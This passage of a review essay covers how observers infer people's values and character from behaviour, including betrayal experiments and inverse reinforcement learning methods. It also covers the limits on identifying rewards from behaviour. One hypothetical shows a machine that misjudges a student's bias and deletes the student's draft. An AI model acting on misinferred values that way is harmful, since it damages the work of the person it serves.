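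The unfairness comes from tenants leaving and so observing no more, not from Bayes' rule. Tenants who leave believe there is a 20% chance that their flatmate is considerate, and exactly 20% of the flatmates they leave are. More careful reasoning about the same evenings would not remove the unfairness. The tenant would have to stay longer or ask people who had lived with the flatmate for years. Colleagues and relatives cannot easily leave, so they have a better chance of finding out that they were wrong.

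This gives observers who value the relationship a reason to be slower to condemn than the evidence alone would justify. Crockett and colleagues report that moral inference departs from standard Bayesian inference in ways that may help people maintain relationships. However, believing the best of someone is different from believing the worst and deciding to stay anyway.

People who cannot leave an interaction may watch someone they suspect more closely. In *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* (Son and Yoo, 2026), 48 people used a joystick to chase a fleeing target alongside a computer-controlled opponent. A hidden number, F, set the opponent's intentions, from 0 (catching the target itself) to 1 (herding the target towards the player). Players watched a clip of about two seconds, decided whether to speed the opponent up or slow it down, and then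 joined the chase. After the decision, the researchers secretly lowered F in some blocks of trials ("betrayal") and raised it in others ("unexpected help").

After a betrayal, players chose to speed up the opponent less often than its behaviour in the next clip warranted. Unexpected help produced no clear bias in the other direction. Players also looked more at the opponent while it was betraying them, even though looking away from their own avatar made their movements less steady and cost them money. Those who looked longer tended to treat the opponent as more competitive on the next trial (p = 0.017).

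Son and Yoo suggest that people who watch betrayal closely but overlook help get a one-sided sample of others' behaviour. Their experiment does not establish this, because they recorded where people looked without controlling it and did not preregister the analyses. They also trained an artificial neural network on the task and found that reversing how it weighted the player's and the opponent's movements usually reversed its bias. This shows that the explanation could work, but people may differ from the network.

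In a betrayal block, the opponent really did become less cooperative after each decision, so slowing it down was partly a sensible precaution. Players might have made these choices because they had learned to expect the change, without misreading the clip. The bias disappeared as soon as the block ended, which fits this explanation, though a simple precaution should also have made players more trusting after unexpected help. Asking them to rate the opponent's intentions in the clip, separately from choosing its speed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

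A second experiment with 14 people changed the amount of betrayal gradually. At the same current level of betrayal, players were more suspicious when it had been rising than when it had been falling. So an observer's conclusion can depend on the order of events as well as their number.

### What the agent was thinking

Observers sometimes know what a person thinks of their own behaviour, because people talk about what they do. Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, gave 302 people short descriptions of everyday misbehaviour. One version read "Sam often speeds while driving", and others added that he thought it was wrong or that he didn't. Compared with the version that left out his opinion, participants rated Sam's character as better when he thought speeding was wrong and worse when he didn't. Yet they rated the speeding itself as more wrong when he disapproved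 of it.

A second study, with 391 people, suggested that the better rating depended on what participants thought Sam wished he wanted. Philosophers call such a wish a metadesire. For example, an addict may crave a drug and also wish that the craving would not lead them to take it. Participants thought that someone who disapproved of their own behaviour would prefer to stop, and this statistically explained much of the better rating. A third study found the same pattern when each of 1,092 people read about only one person, so the pattern does not depend on seeing the versions side by side.

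The earlier worked example can include this kind of evidence. After the agent accepts £5 for 5 shocks, the observer's average estimate of κ is 0.28. Suppose the probability that the agent thinks accepting is wrong equals the agent's κ. If the observer then learns that the agent did think it was wrong, the estimate rises to 0.40, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

If the observer has only the agent's claim of regret, the evidence is weaker. Suppose half of those who saw nothing wrong with taking the money would claim to regret it anyway. The estimate then rises only to 0.31, and if everybody would claim regret, it doesn't rise at all.

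*Goal inference in moral narratives* tested how audiences handle this problem. Researchers paid narrators to describe the same action twice, once to appear morally good and once to appear bad. Audiences were very good at detecting which impression a narrator wanted to make, but their judgements of character still moved in the direction the narrator intended. Audiences were more suspicious of narrators who wanted to look good, as they should be if more people have a reason to overstate their goodness than to understate it.

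Observers also guess at thoughts that nobody has reported. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Moral character evaluation*, asked participants what was probably going through a person's mind during a moral dilemma, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Participants answered before learning what the person did, so they could not have invented the thoughts to explain the choice.

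Critcher and colleagues propose that people give credit for an act when they think the agent already had a good reason for it in mind. On this view, someone who diverts the trolley while thinking of the five lives would get more credit than someone who never thought of them. Across eight studies, they found that observers use guesses about what the agent had in mind even when no question prompts them to, and that cues with no moral content, such as whether the agent had to decide quickly, affect these guesses.

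Thoughts are reasonable evidence of character if they predict what people will do next, but the evidence that they do is less reassuring. The hypocritical blamers in Contreras-Huerta and colleagues' study were less willing to help a stranger. This does not contradict Schwartz and Inbar, because blaming others differs from disapproving of one's own behaviour. But Schwartz and Inbar's participants rated the character of Sam, a hypothetical driver. The study did not test whether real drivers who think speeding is wrong are kinder, or slow down sooner, than drivers who don't.

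## Inferring values from sequences of actions

In the shock task, each choice is a single trade-off between money and pain, and no choice affects the next offer. Everyday behaviour usually involves longer sequences of actions, many of which matter only because of what they lead to. Someone walking to a cash machine, for example, probably doesn't value the machine itself, so an observer has to work out the purpose of the walk to learn anything about the person's values.

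### A detour at midnight

Suppose a nurse comes home from a late shift and wants a glass of water. The quick way to the kitchen is through the living room, where a flatmate is asleep on the sofa, and the slow way is through the porch, along a side path and across the yard to the back door. Computer scientists would model this choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's action.

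| Part of the model | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | A situation the agent can be in | Where the nurse is, and whether the flatmate is awake |
| Action | Something the agent can do in a state | Walk to an adjoining place |
| Transition | The probability of each next state | Entering the living room wakes the flatmate half the time |
| Reward function | What each state or action is worth to the agent | −1 for each step, −w if the flatmate wakes |
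| Policy | A rule for what to do in every state | From the hall, go to the porch; from the porch, take the side path |

Here w is the weight the nurse gives to the flatmate's sleep, measured in steps. The quick way takes two steps and has a 50% chance of waking the flatmate, so its expected total reward is −2 − w/2. The slow way takes four steps, so its total reward is −4. The nurse is indifferent when w = 4.

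The total reward that an agent who plans well can expect from a state onwards is called the value of that state:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and p is the probability of moving to each next state s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, though it can be 1 in a problem as short as this one. Reward differs from value. Standing in the yard gives the nurse no pleasure, but it has a higher value than standing on the porch because the yard is nearer the kitchen.

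An observer can now treat the two routes like the two options in the shock task. With a choice consistency of 1, and three equally likely values of w, seeing the nurse take the slow way has this effect:

| w | Chance of taking the slow way | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 8 | 88% | 59% |

The observer's average estimate of w rises from 4 to 6. An observer who judged only the first step would see a thirsty person walk out of the house and might conclude that the nurse likes the cold.

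### How people work out a plan

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people understand behaviour by running a model of planning backwards. The observer considers how an agent would act if it had each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find the goals that best explain its movements.

They tested this with animated figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. A figure could move in eight directions or stand still. Until it reaches its goal, the model gives it a penalty of 1 for each straight move or for standing still, and √2 for each diagonal move. The figure should therefore take the shortest path to its goal, although the model allows for mistakes. In one experiment people judged the goal while the figure was still moving, in another they judged it in retrospect, and in a third they predicted what the figure would do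 next.

The experiments also compared different assumptions about goals. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter.

A small calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a street has a café at one end and a station at the other, and each step towards one of them is 7.4 times as likely if the woman is going there as if she is going to the other. She takes three steps towards the café and then three towards the station. An observer who assumes that she has had one destination all along ends up thinking the two equally likely, because the steps cancel out. An observer who allows a 10% chance of a change of mind between one step and the next ends up 97% sure that she is now going to the station.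 An observer who allows for errands could conclude that she had been going to the station from the start, by way of a postbox.

Baker and colleagues concluded that people's judgements were approximately rational and that people use different kinds of goal in different situations. This is good evidence for inverse planning in mazes, where efficiency is easy to define. The model also assumed that the figures could see the whole maze, so they never took a wrong turn out of ignorance. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues dropped this assumption in the 2017 model described earlier.

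Knowing an agent's goal helps an observer predict what the agent will do when circumstances change. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used an earlier version of the model to make such predictions. If the flatmate is away, an observer who thinks the nurse cares about the flatmate's sleep should expect the nurse to take the quick way, whereas one who has only noticed that the nurse goes round by the yard would expect the nurse to go that way again.

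### Inverse reinforcement learning

A goal in these mazes is a place to reach. A reward function can assign a value to every state, so it can represent a nurse who wants water and also wants to keep quiet. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the whole function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) credits Ng and Russell with introducing it in 2000. Engineers wanted it because they often cannot write down a suitable reward, such as for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg.

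The original formulation assumes that the agent's policy is optimal and looks for reward functions under which that is true. In every state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much expected reward as any alternative. If the nurse always takes the slow way, w must be at least 4, but it could be 5 or 500. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, since every route is then equally good. If the nurse crosses the living room even once, the only nonzero reward function of this form has w equal to exactly 4.

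Early algorithms added criteria for choosing among the possible answers. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004), for example, searched for a policy that matched the demonstrator's average on features of behaviour such as the number of steps or the number of times the flatmate woke up.

The maximum-entropy approach, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for inconsistent behaviour. It makes the probability of a plan proportional to exp(R), where R is the plan's total reward, so each extra unit of reward makes a plan about 2.7 times as likely. It is called "maximum entropy" because, of all the probability distributions over plans that match the observed averages, it uses the one that adds the fewest further assumptions.

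The algorithm fits the reward by comparing predicted counts with observed ones. Suppose the nurse takes the slow way on 15 nights out of 20 and crosses the living room on the other five. If the algorithm starts with w = 4, it predicts ten crossings. It then raises w, recomputes the policy and counts again until the predicted number is also five, at w ≈ 6.2.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward function R instead of a single best estimate:

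P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R)

With the same three candidate values of w as before, the same 20 nights give a 79% chance that w is 8 and a 21% chance that it is 4. A prior also helps when behaviour is perfectly consistent. If the nurse took the slow way every night, the maximum-entropy estimate of w would keep growing, because no finite w makes the slow way certain.

These algorithms are now mostly starting points for later methods. They have to solve the planning problem again for every reward function they try, and the problem grows quickly, since ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Later methods use neural networks to represent the reward, or learn from recorded behaviour without an explicit model of the transitions. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and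 improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of IRL.

Economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics but interpret the noise differently. In their models, the agent may choose perfectly well based on something the researcher cannot see. For example, the nurse's five crossings of the living room could have been on rainy nights. Rawat and Rust show that this interpretation can lead to the same choice probabilities as the one used in IRL, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether the nurse was careless or wanted to stay dry.

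### Learning how much other people count

These methods apply to values of any kind, not just moral ones, since a reward function can be about anything. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to situations in which one agent helps or hinders another, for example in climbing a hill. The observer must then infer a goal that concerns another agent's goal.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* expresses such concern as a number. For two agents, the first agent's full reward is

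R₁ = r₁ + λ₁r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are what each agent wants for itself, and λ₁ is the first agent's altruism. An agent with λ = 1 cares equally about both, one with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ wants the other to do badly. Harm aversion in the shock task cannot be negative, so it has no room for spite. The observer in the shock task also knows that the agent wants money, whereas here the observer has to learn what everybody wants as well as how much they care about each other.

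Concern for others can be hard to tell apart from personal preference when the same people are always observed together. The nurse may go through the yard to avoid waking the flatmate on the sofa, or to enjoy the night air. If a guest who sleeps through anything takes the flatmate's place, a considerate nurse will go through the living room, while one who likes the night air will still go outside. The researchers therefore observed simulated agents in several different groups.

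Their preferred method first estimates each agent's policy, then looks for rewards that would make the policy nearly optimal. In randomly generated three-player games, its error in estimating altruism fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with four, using the same total amount of data, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error of a second method, which assumes that the agents' policies are in equilibrium, fell only from 0.059 to 0.040, so the benefit of extra groups depends on the method as well as the data.

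An experiment in a simulated kitchen showed what can go wrong when the separation fails. The researchers used the behaviour of three chefs, all selfish or slightly antisocial, to build AI partners that were meant to show any desired level of altruism. With the preferred method and data from all three pairings of chefs, raising the AI's intended altruism helped its partner almost as much as it would have if the chefs' real wants had been known. With a rival method given only one pairing, raising the intended altruism did not help the partner and sometimes did harm, because the AI was serving the wrong wants.

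The model assumes that agents know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. People may not know what others want, and they may be generous to friends but indifferent to strangers. The experiments also used only simulated agents.

### What a value means and how much it counts

Two people may disagree because they care about different things, or because they understand the same value differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. Its method first learns what each value means in a given setting (its grounding), then how much weight each agent gives it.

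In their running example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway. Like κ, the weights depend on the units. If the efficiency scores were three times as large, a driver with the same weights would take the city route.

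To learn the grounding, the method needs experts to compare pairs of routes and state how much better one serves a value. In the example above, the city route would score 0.57 against the motorway on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability, where 0.5 is a tie. A neural network learns rewards that reproduce these scores. Observed choices alone would be a poor substitute, because a driver who always takes the best of three routes never shows which of the other two is worse.

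The second stage keeps these rewards fixed and adjusts only the agent's weights. It uses maximum-entropy IRL, comparing how often the real agent and the predicted agent take each action in each state, much as the earlier example compared crossings of the living room.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method in two simulated settings. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible at any cost. The method recovered every firefighter's weights to within about 0.002. In the second, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Here the predictions were good but some of the weights were wrong:

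| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences between routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |

The first driver does not care about sustainability, but the method infers that they care about it somewhat. Faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. The error hardly affects predictions as long as this correlation holds. But if a new road saved one unit of time and used four more units of fuel, with comfort unchanged, the driver would take it, whereas the learned weights would predict that they would not.

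Even the firefighter result is a best case, because the researchers gave the second stage the simulated agents' exact policies, which amounts to unlimited observation, and those agents followed the weighted sum that the method assumes. The method also requires everyone to agree about what the values mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. If two coworkers differ over this, a method with one shared definition will probably make one of them appear to care less about fairness.

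### Altruism learned from two groups of players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied IRL to real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online cooking game. Each player made onion soup beside another chef. The other chef was really a computer program and had to walk further for onions. Players could pass it onions across a counter, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup.

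In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered and White players shared 0.14. The gap was less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a good deal. It may reflect gender as well as culture, since women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender also seemed to influence behaviour.

They fitted one reward function to each group with maximum-entropy IRL, using 18 numbers to describe the game at each moment. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. These functions describe group averages, so they provide little information about any individual player. In six new kitchen layouts, the function learned from Latino players still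 favoured sharing more than the other did.

The researchers then applied the two functions to a different problem, in which an AI agent could keep money or donate it to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino function donated more. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds, because the researchers decided by hand that an onion in the game corresponded to money in the new problem. Given that choice, an agent that put a weight of 0.27 on the other's money could be expected to donate more than one that put a weight of 0.08 on it. No human players took part in the donation problem, and Oliveira and colleagues suggest that future research test whether Latino and White participants differ in it. They cite a finding that Maasai men play a trust game differently when researchers frame it as a local gift-giving custom.

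The players' altruism also changed during the game. After a round working on the difficult side of the kitchen, players who had received help shared more than before, while those who had received none behaved about the same. A function learned from the first round would have been out of date for many of them.

### Things wanted for the sake of other things

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People want some things for their own sake (final values) and others for what they lead to (instrumental values). A single utility function can show that a person prefers one thing to another, but not that they want the preferred thing only as a means to something else.

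The main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu because she doesn't want to be ill. An IRL observer might conclude that she finds vaccination itself rewarding. That conclusion would misdescribe her reasons and leave the observer with no grounds for inferring that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about.

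Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, although she gives it no intrinsic value. If she rates the discomfort of the injection at −2, she should have it. If she hears that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value drops to zero and she should stay at home. An observer who had recorded a reward of 6 for vaccination itself would still expect her to get vaccinated.

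The best reply is that IRL can already represent this. The nurse's yard had value without reward, and a model can treat Miriam's vaccination the same way, with a penalty for having flu and a transition that makes flu less likely after the injection. De Font-Reaulx accepts that such models could express the relation, so the objection is to a common way of using IRL, not to IRL itself.

Even with such a model, an observer cannot tell from one visit to the clinic which description is right. But if the observer began at even odds and assumed a choice consistency of 1, seeing Miriam stay at home in the year the vaccine was useless would make them 98% sure that she had wanted protection from flu and not the vaccination itself. She might also have been protecting a frail father, which would matter a good deal to anyone judging her character.

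The problem arises in practice. One feature that Oliveira and colleagues rewarded was an onion on the shared counter, which helps nobody unless the other chef picks it up. An agent that valued this for its own sake might keep leaving onions there even after the other chef had gone home. Similarly, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts all values on one level, even though a driver, for example, may want to save time only because a child is waiting at school.

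De Font-Reaulx thinks that instrumental relations would also let machines predict values they have never seen anyone act on. Few people have ever had to show that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone who knows that they value their health can infer it. This seems right for the scorpion, because nearly everything a person cares about gives them a reason to keep it out. Inferring values this way helps less when basic values conflict, because we can know that someone values both safety and freedom without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other.

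Instrumental values also depend on beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who smokes only because they believe it is nearly harmless, and asks whether an AI should help them get cigarettes. An observer who recorded only that this person values smoking could not distinguish them from a smoker who knows and accepts the risks.

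## Can behaviour alone determine a person's values?

The choice rule in the shock task gives the same probabilities if β and V both change sign, because it depends only on their product. Suppose two agents can each give a stranger 3 extra shocks, with no money at stake. One is cruel, so each shock is worth +1 to them, and their β is 1. The other is kind, so each shock is worth −1 to them, but their β is −1, so they usually pick the option they like less. βV is 3 for both agents, so both give the shocks 95% of the time. They would respond alike to every offer, so watching them for longer would not help to tell them apart.

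Good behaviour is also compatible with opposite values. The good agent in the shock experiments likes money and dislikes the stranger's pain. An agent who dislikes money, enjoys the stranger's pain and always acts against its own preferences would refuse exactly the same offers.

The models exclude such agents by assuming that β is positive. The shock model also keeps κ between 0 and 1, so nobody in it can dislike money or enjoy another person's pain. Both restrictions are assumptions about people that no set of choices could confirm. They seem safe enough for a person's behaviour as a whole, but people do act against their own wishes in particular areas. A shy man may badly want to comfort a grieving colleague and still walk past her door every day. An observer who assumes that β is positive will conclude that he doesn't care.

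### What more observation can settle

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten and dividing β by ten also leaves behaviour unchanged. This does no harm, because the agent still ranks every course of action in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that an observer who assumes the wrong β can still recover the right ranking. If an agent with β = 1 gives a pound a weight of 0.3 and a shock a weight of 0.7, an observer who takes β to be 10 will infer weights of 0.03 and 0.07. The price per shock is £2.33 either way. (The assumed β did affect the estimate of κ in the earlier worked example, but there the two weights had to add up to 1, so the observer could not shrink them both.)

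Other ambiguities do matter, but the observer can remove them by watching the agent in a different situation. The nurse may go round by the yard at midnight to avoid waking the flatmate. If waking the flatmate carries a penalty of 8, the quick way (two steps and a 50% chance of waking the flatmate) is worth −6 to the nurse and the slow way (four steps) is worth −4. But a nurse who doesn't care about the flatmate, and simply dislikes crossing the living room, with a fixed penalty of 4, would give the two routes the same values. If a thick carpet cut the chance of waking the flatmate to 10%, the quick way would be worth −2.8 to the considerate nurse, and only that nurse would switch to it.

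Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. If a reward function r explains an agent's behaviour, so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

where h can assign any number to each state. In the nurse's case, γ is 1 and h is −8 when the flatmate is awake and 0 otherwise, which moves the cost of waking the flatmate onto the act of crossing the room. The two functions predict the same behaviour only while the transition probabilities p stay the same.

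A simple count shows why something has to be missing. Choice probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either is. In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. Because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, one too few for every state. Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey covers several ways to make up the difference:

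| What the observer adds | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A known reward for one action in every state | Supplies the missing number for each state | If the known reward is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but the other rewards are wrong too |
| A formula with few unknowns, such as κ | Leaves fewer numbers to find | The agent's values may not follow the formula |
| The assumption that the agent's beliefs are accurate | Lets choices reveal rewards | The agent may be mistaken, like the one who doubts the shocks |
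| The same agent in a sufficiently different environment | Fixes the rewards up to a constant | The agent's values may differ between the two |

Researchers studying readers of serialised fiction, for instance, could assume that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. Sometimes researchers know the reward and have to infer the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win their service games, so economists could infer what players believed about their chances from where they aimed their serves. The economists attributed the players' mistakes to distorted beliefs.

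All these remedies assume that agents choose well by their own standards, apart from some noise. Rawat and Rust point out that people cannot be perfect optimisers, because a computer program can beat every human at chess. They add that there is little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly.

### Values and rationality from the same choices

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming that the person being observed is rational. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does. The observer only has to work out which reward function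 and planner produce that behaviour.

Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no values. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

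Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why a preference for simple hypotheses, which scientists routinely use to deal with silly ones, doesn't rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For someone who always refuses to shock a stranger for less than £2.33, the table gives a sensible explanation and four rivals that fit the behaviour equally well.

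| Account | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Money, but also to spare the stranger pain | Takes the option they value more |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses |
| Greedy | To do whatever they in fact do | Takes the action they like most at that moment |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid whatever they in fact do | Takes the action they like least at that moment |
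| Reversed | The stranger's pain, and less money | Takes the option they value less |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts are degenerate, meaning that they restate the behaviour without explaining it. A program for any of them needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines. Running any account's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so every account contains a description of it and none can be much shorter than the degenerate ones.

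Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible account is longer, because it has to specify where the person's choices fall short of what they want and by how much. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to include the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such judgements also vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions, so they seem to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. If so, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate accounts.

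The reversed account differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. These cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. Their programs are also about the same length, which means simplicity gives little reason to prefer a person's real values to their exact opposite.

### How strong is the argument?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the single character 0 and every rival is enormously long. They therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward function, take little code. This restriction seems fair, but "reasonable" has no settled definition.

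Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate accounts are nearly as short as any other and the reversed account is about as long as the sensible one. They only conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments, including the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

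A critic could object that the shortest way to describe everything a person would do may be to describe what they want and how they think. The degenerate accounts would then have to contain the sensible one, plus a few lines to disguise it. Even a few lines could matter, because the usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves an account's probability for every extra bit. Twenty extra bits would make an account about a million times less likely. The proofs don't rule this out, so the claim that simplicity positively favours the wrong answer depends on the conjecture.

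The same reply works less well against the reversed account. A programmer can write a planner to find the highest reward or the lowest cost, and neither program need be longer than the other. A simplicity rule might still favour one by a few bits, but that would probably reflect how the programming language handles minus signs, not anything about the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that people can know what others want. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people cannot have got these assumptions from observation alone. One plausible source is observers' own experience that wanting something usually makes them pursue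 it. But agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Their result changes little about moral inference in the shock model. An observer who watches an agent take £5 for 3 shocks already assumes that the agent does not hate money, and uses the agent's choices to narrow down κ under that assumption.

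### Assuming the biases or learning them

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make the assumed planner more realistic. Researchers can add known biases by hand or try to learn the planner from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took the first approach. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to the immediate future. They also showed why treating all mistakes as random noise can fail. Random mistakes average out, but the observer will take a mistake that someone keeps making for a preference.

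Suppose a woman means to ring her lonely father every evening and never does. The call takes 3 units of effort that evening, and his pleasure would be worth 10 to her the next day, but she counts anything that isn't immediate at a fifth of its value. In the morning, the effort and the pleasure are both still to come, so the call is worth (−3 + 10)/5 = 1.4 to her. By evening the effort is immediate and the call is worth −3 + 10/5 = −1, so she puts it off. After twenty evenings, an observer who assumes noisy rationality, meaning that she chooses what she values most apart from random errors, will conclude that she hardly cares about her father. An observer who suspects that she undervalues later outcomes can look at what she does in the morning. If she asks her sister to ring her at seven and put him on the line, she probably does care about him.

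Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes the student is biased towards immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

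Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents move around a grid with good and bad squares, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as an agent had. Different agents had different biases, such as underestimating the risk of slipping into a bad square, seeing only nearby rewards, or giving in to a small reward on the way to a larger one.

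Learning how an agent plans requires assumptions too. Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This narrows the possibilities, but an agent who always maximises a reward still behaves the same as one who always minimises its opposite. To tell them apart, they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some tasks. The second option resembles how people get to know each other. If I know that a friend wants to catch trains and see her miss three, I learn something about how she plans, which can help me interpret her lateness for dinner.

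Learning the planner could recover the rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. Better networks might change this, since the errors came from the tools available in 2019, not from the idea itself. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

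A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent walks away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, showing which one it wants. Similarly, a colleague who speaks rashly in meetings is easier to read than one who is too cautious to speak up, provided that we know about the rashness.

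### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how they rank all possible ways of behaving. A distance of 0 means that the rankings are identical and 1 that they are opposite, while unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Their results are discouraging:

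| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Distance from the true reward function that the observer cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The discount factor γ | At least 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities | At least 0.5 |
| The agent's observed choice probabilities | Anything up to 1 |

Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can make an observer misjudge what a person wants, as an adaptation of one of Skalse and Abate's examples shows. Suppose a man can go straight home or call on a neighbour first. We can turn any account of what he wants into a second one by adding 990 to the reward for going in to see the neighbour and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, the changes cancel, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. An observer who assumes this discount factor therefore cannot tell the two accounts apart. But if the man's discount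 factor is really 0.98, the later loss counts for only 980, and the second account makes the visit worth 10 more. That could easily reverse the conclusion about whether he wants to go. With larger numbers, the difference could be as large as we like, however small the error.

Mistakes about what actions lead to can also reverse a conclusion. In another of their examples, an agent moves around a slippery grid, where a step to the right may go straight or slide along either diagonal. Suppose each of the three outcomes is equally likely. An agent that gets 1 for every outcome likes stepping right as much as one that gets −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, since both average 1. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the second agent would dislike stepping right because it would always get −1.

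The third result concerns agents with faint preferences. Someone who takes the harmful option 50.5% of the time and someone who takes it 49.5% of the time behave almost identically, but their values favour opposite choices. Considering only agents with large rewards doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel out and leave only a faint preference.

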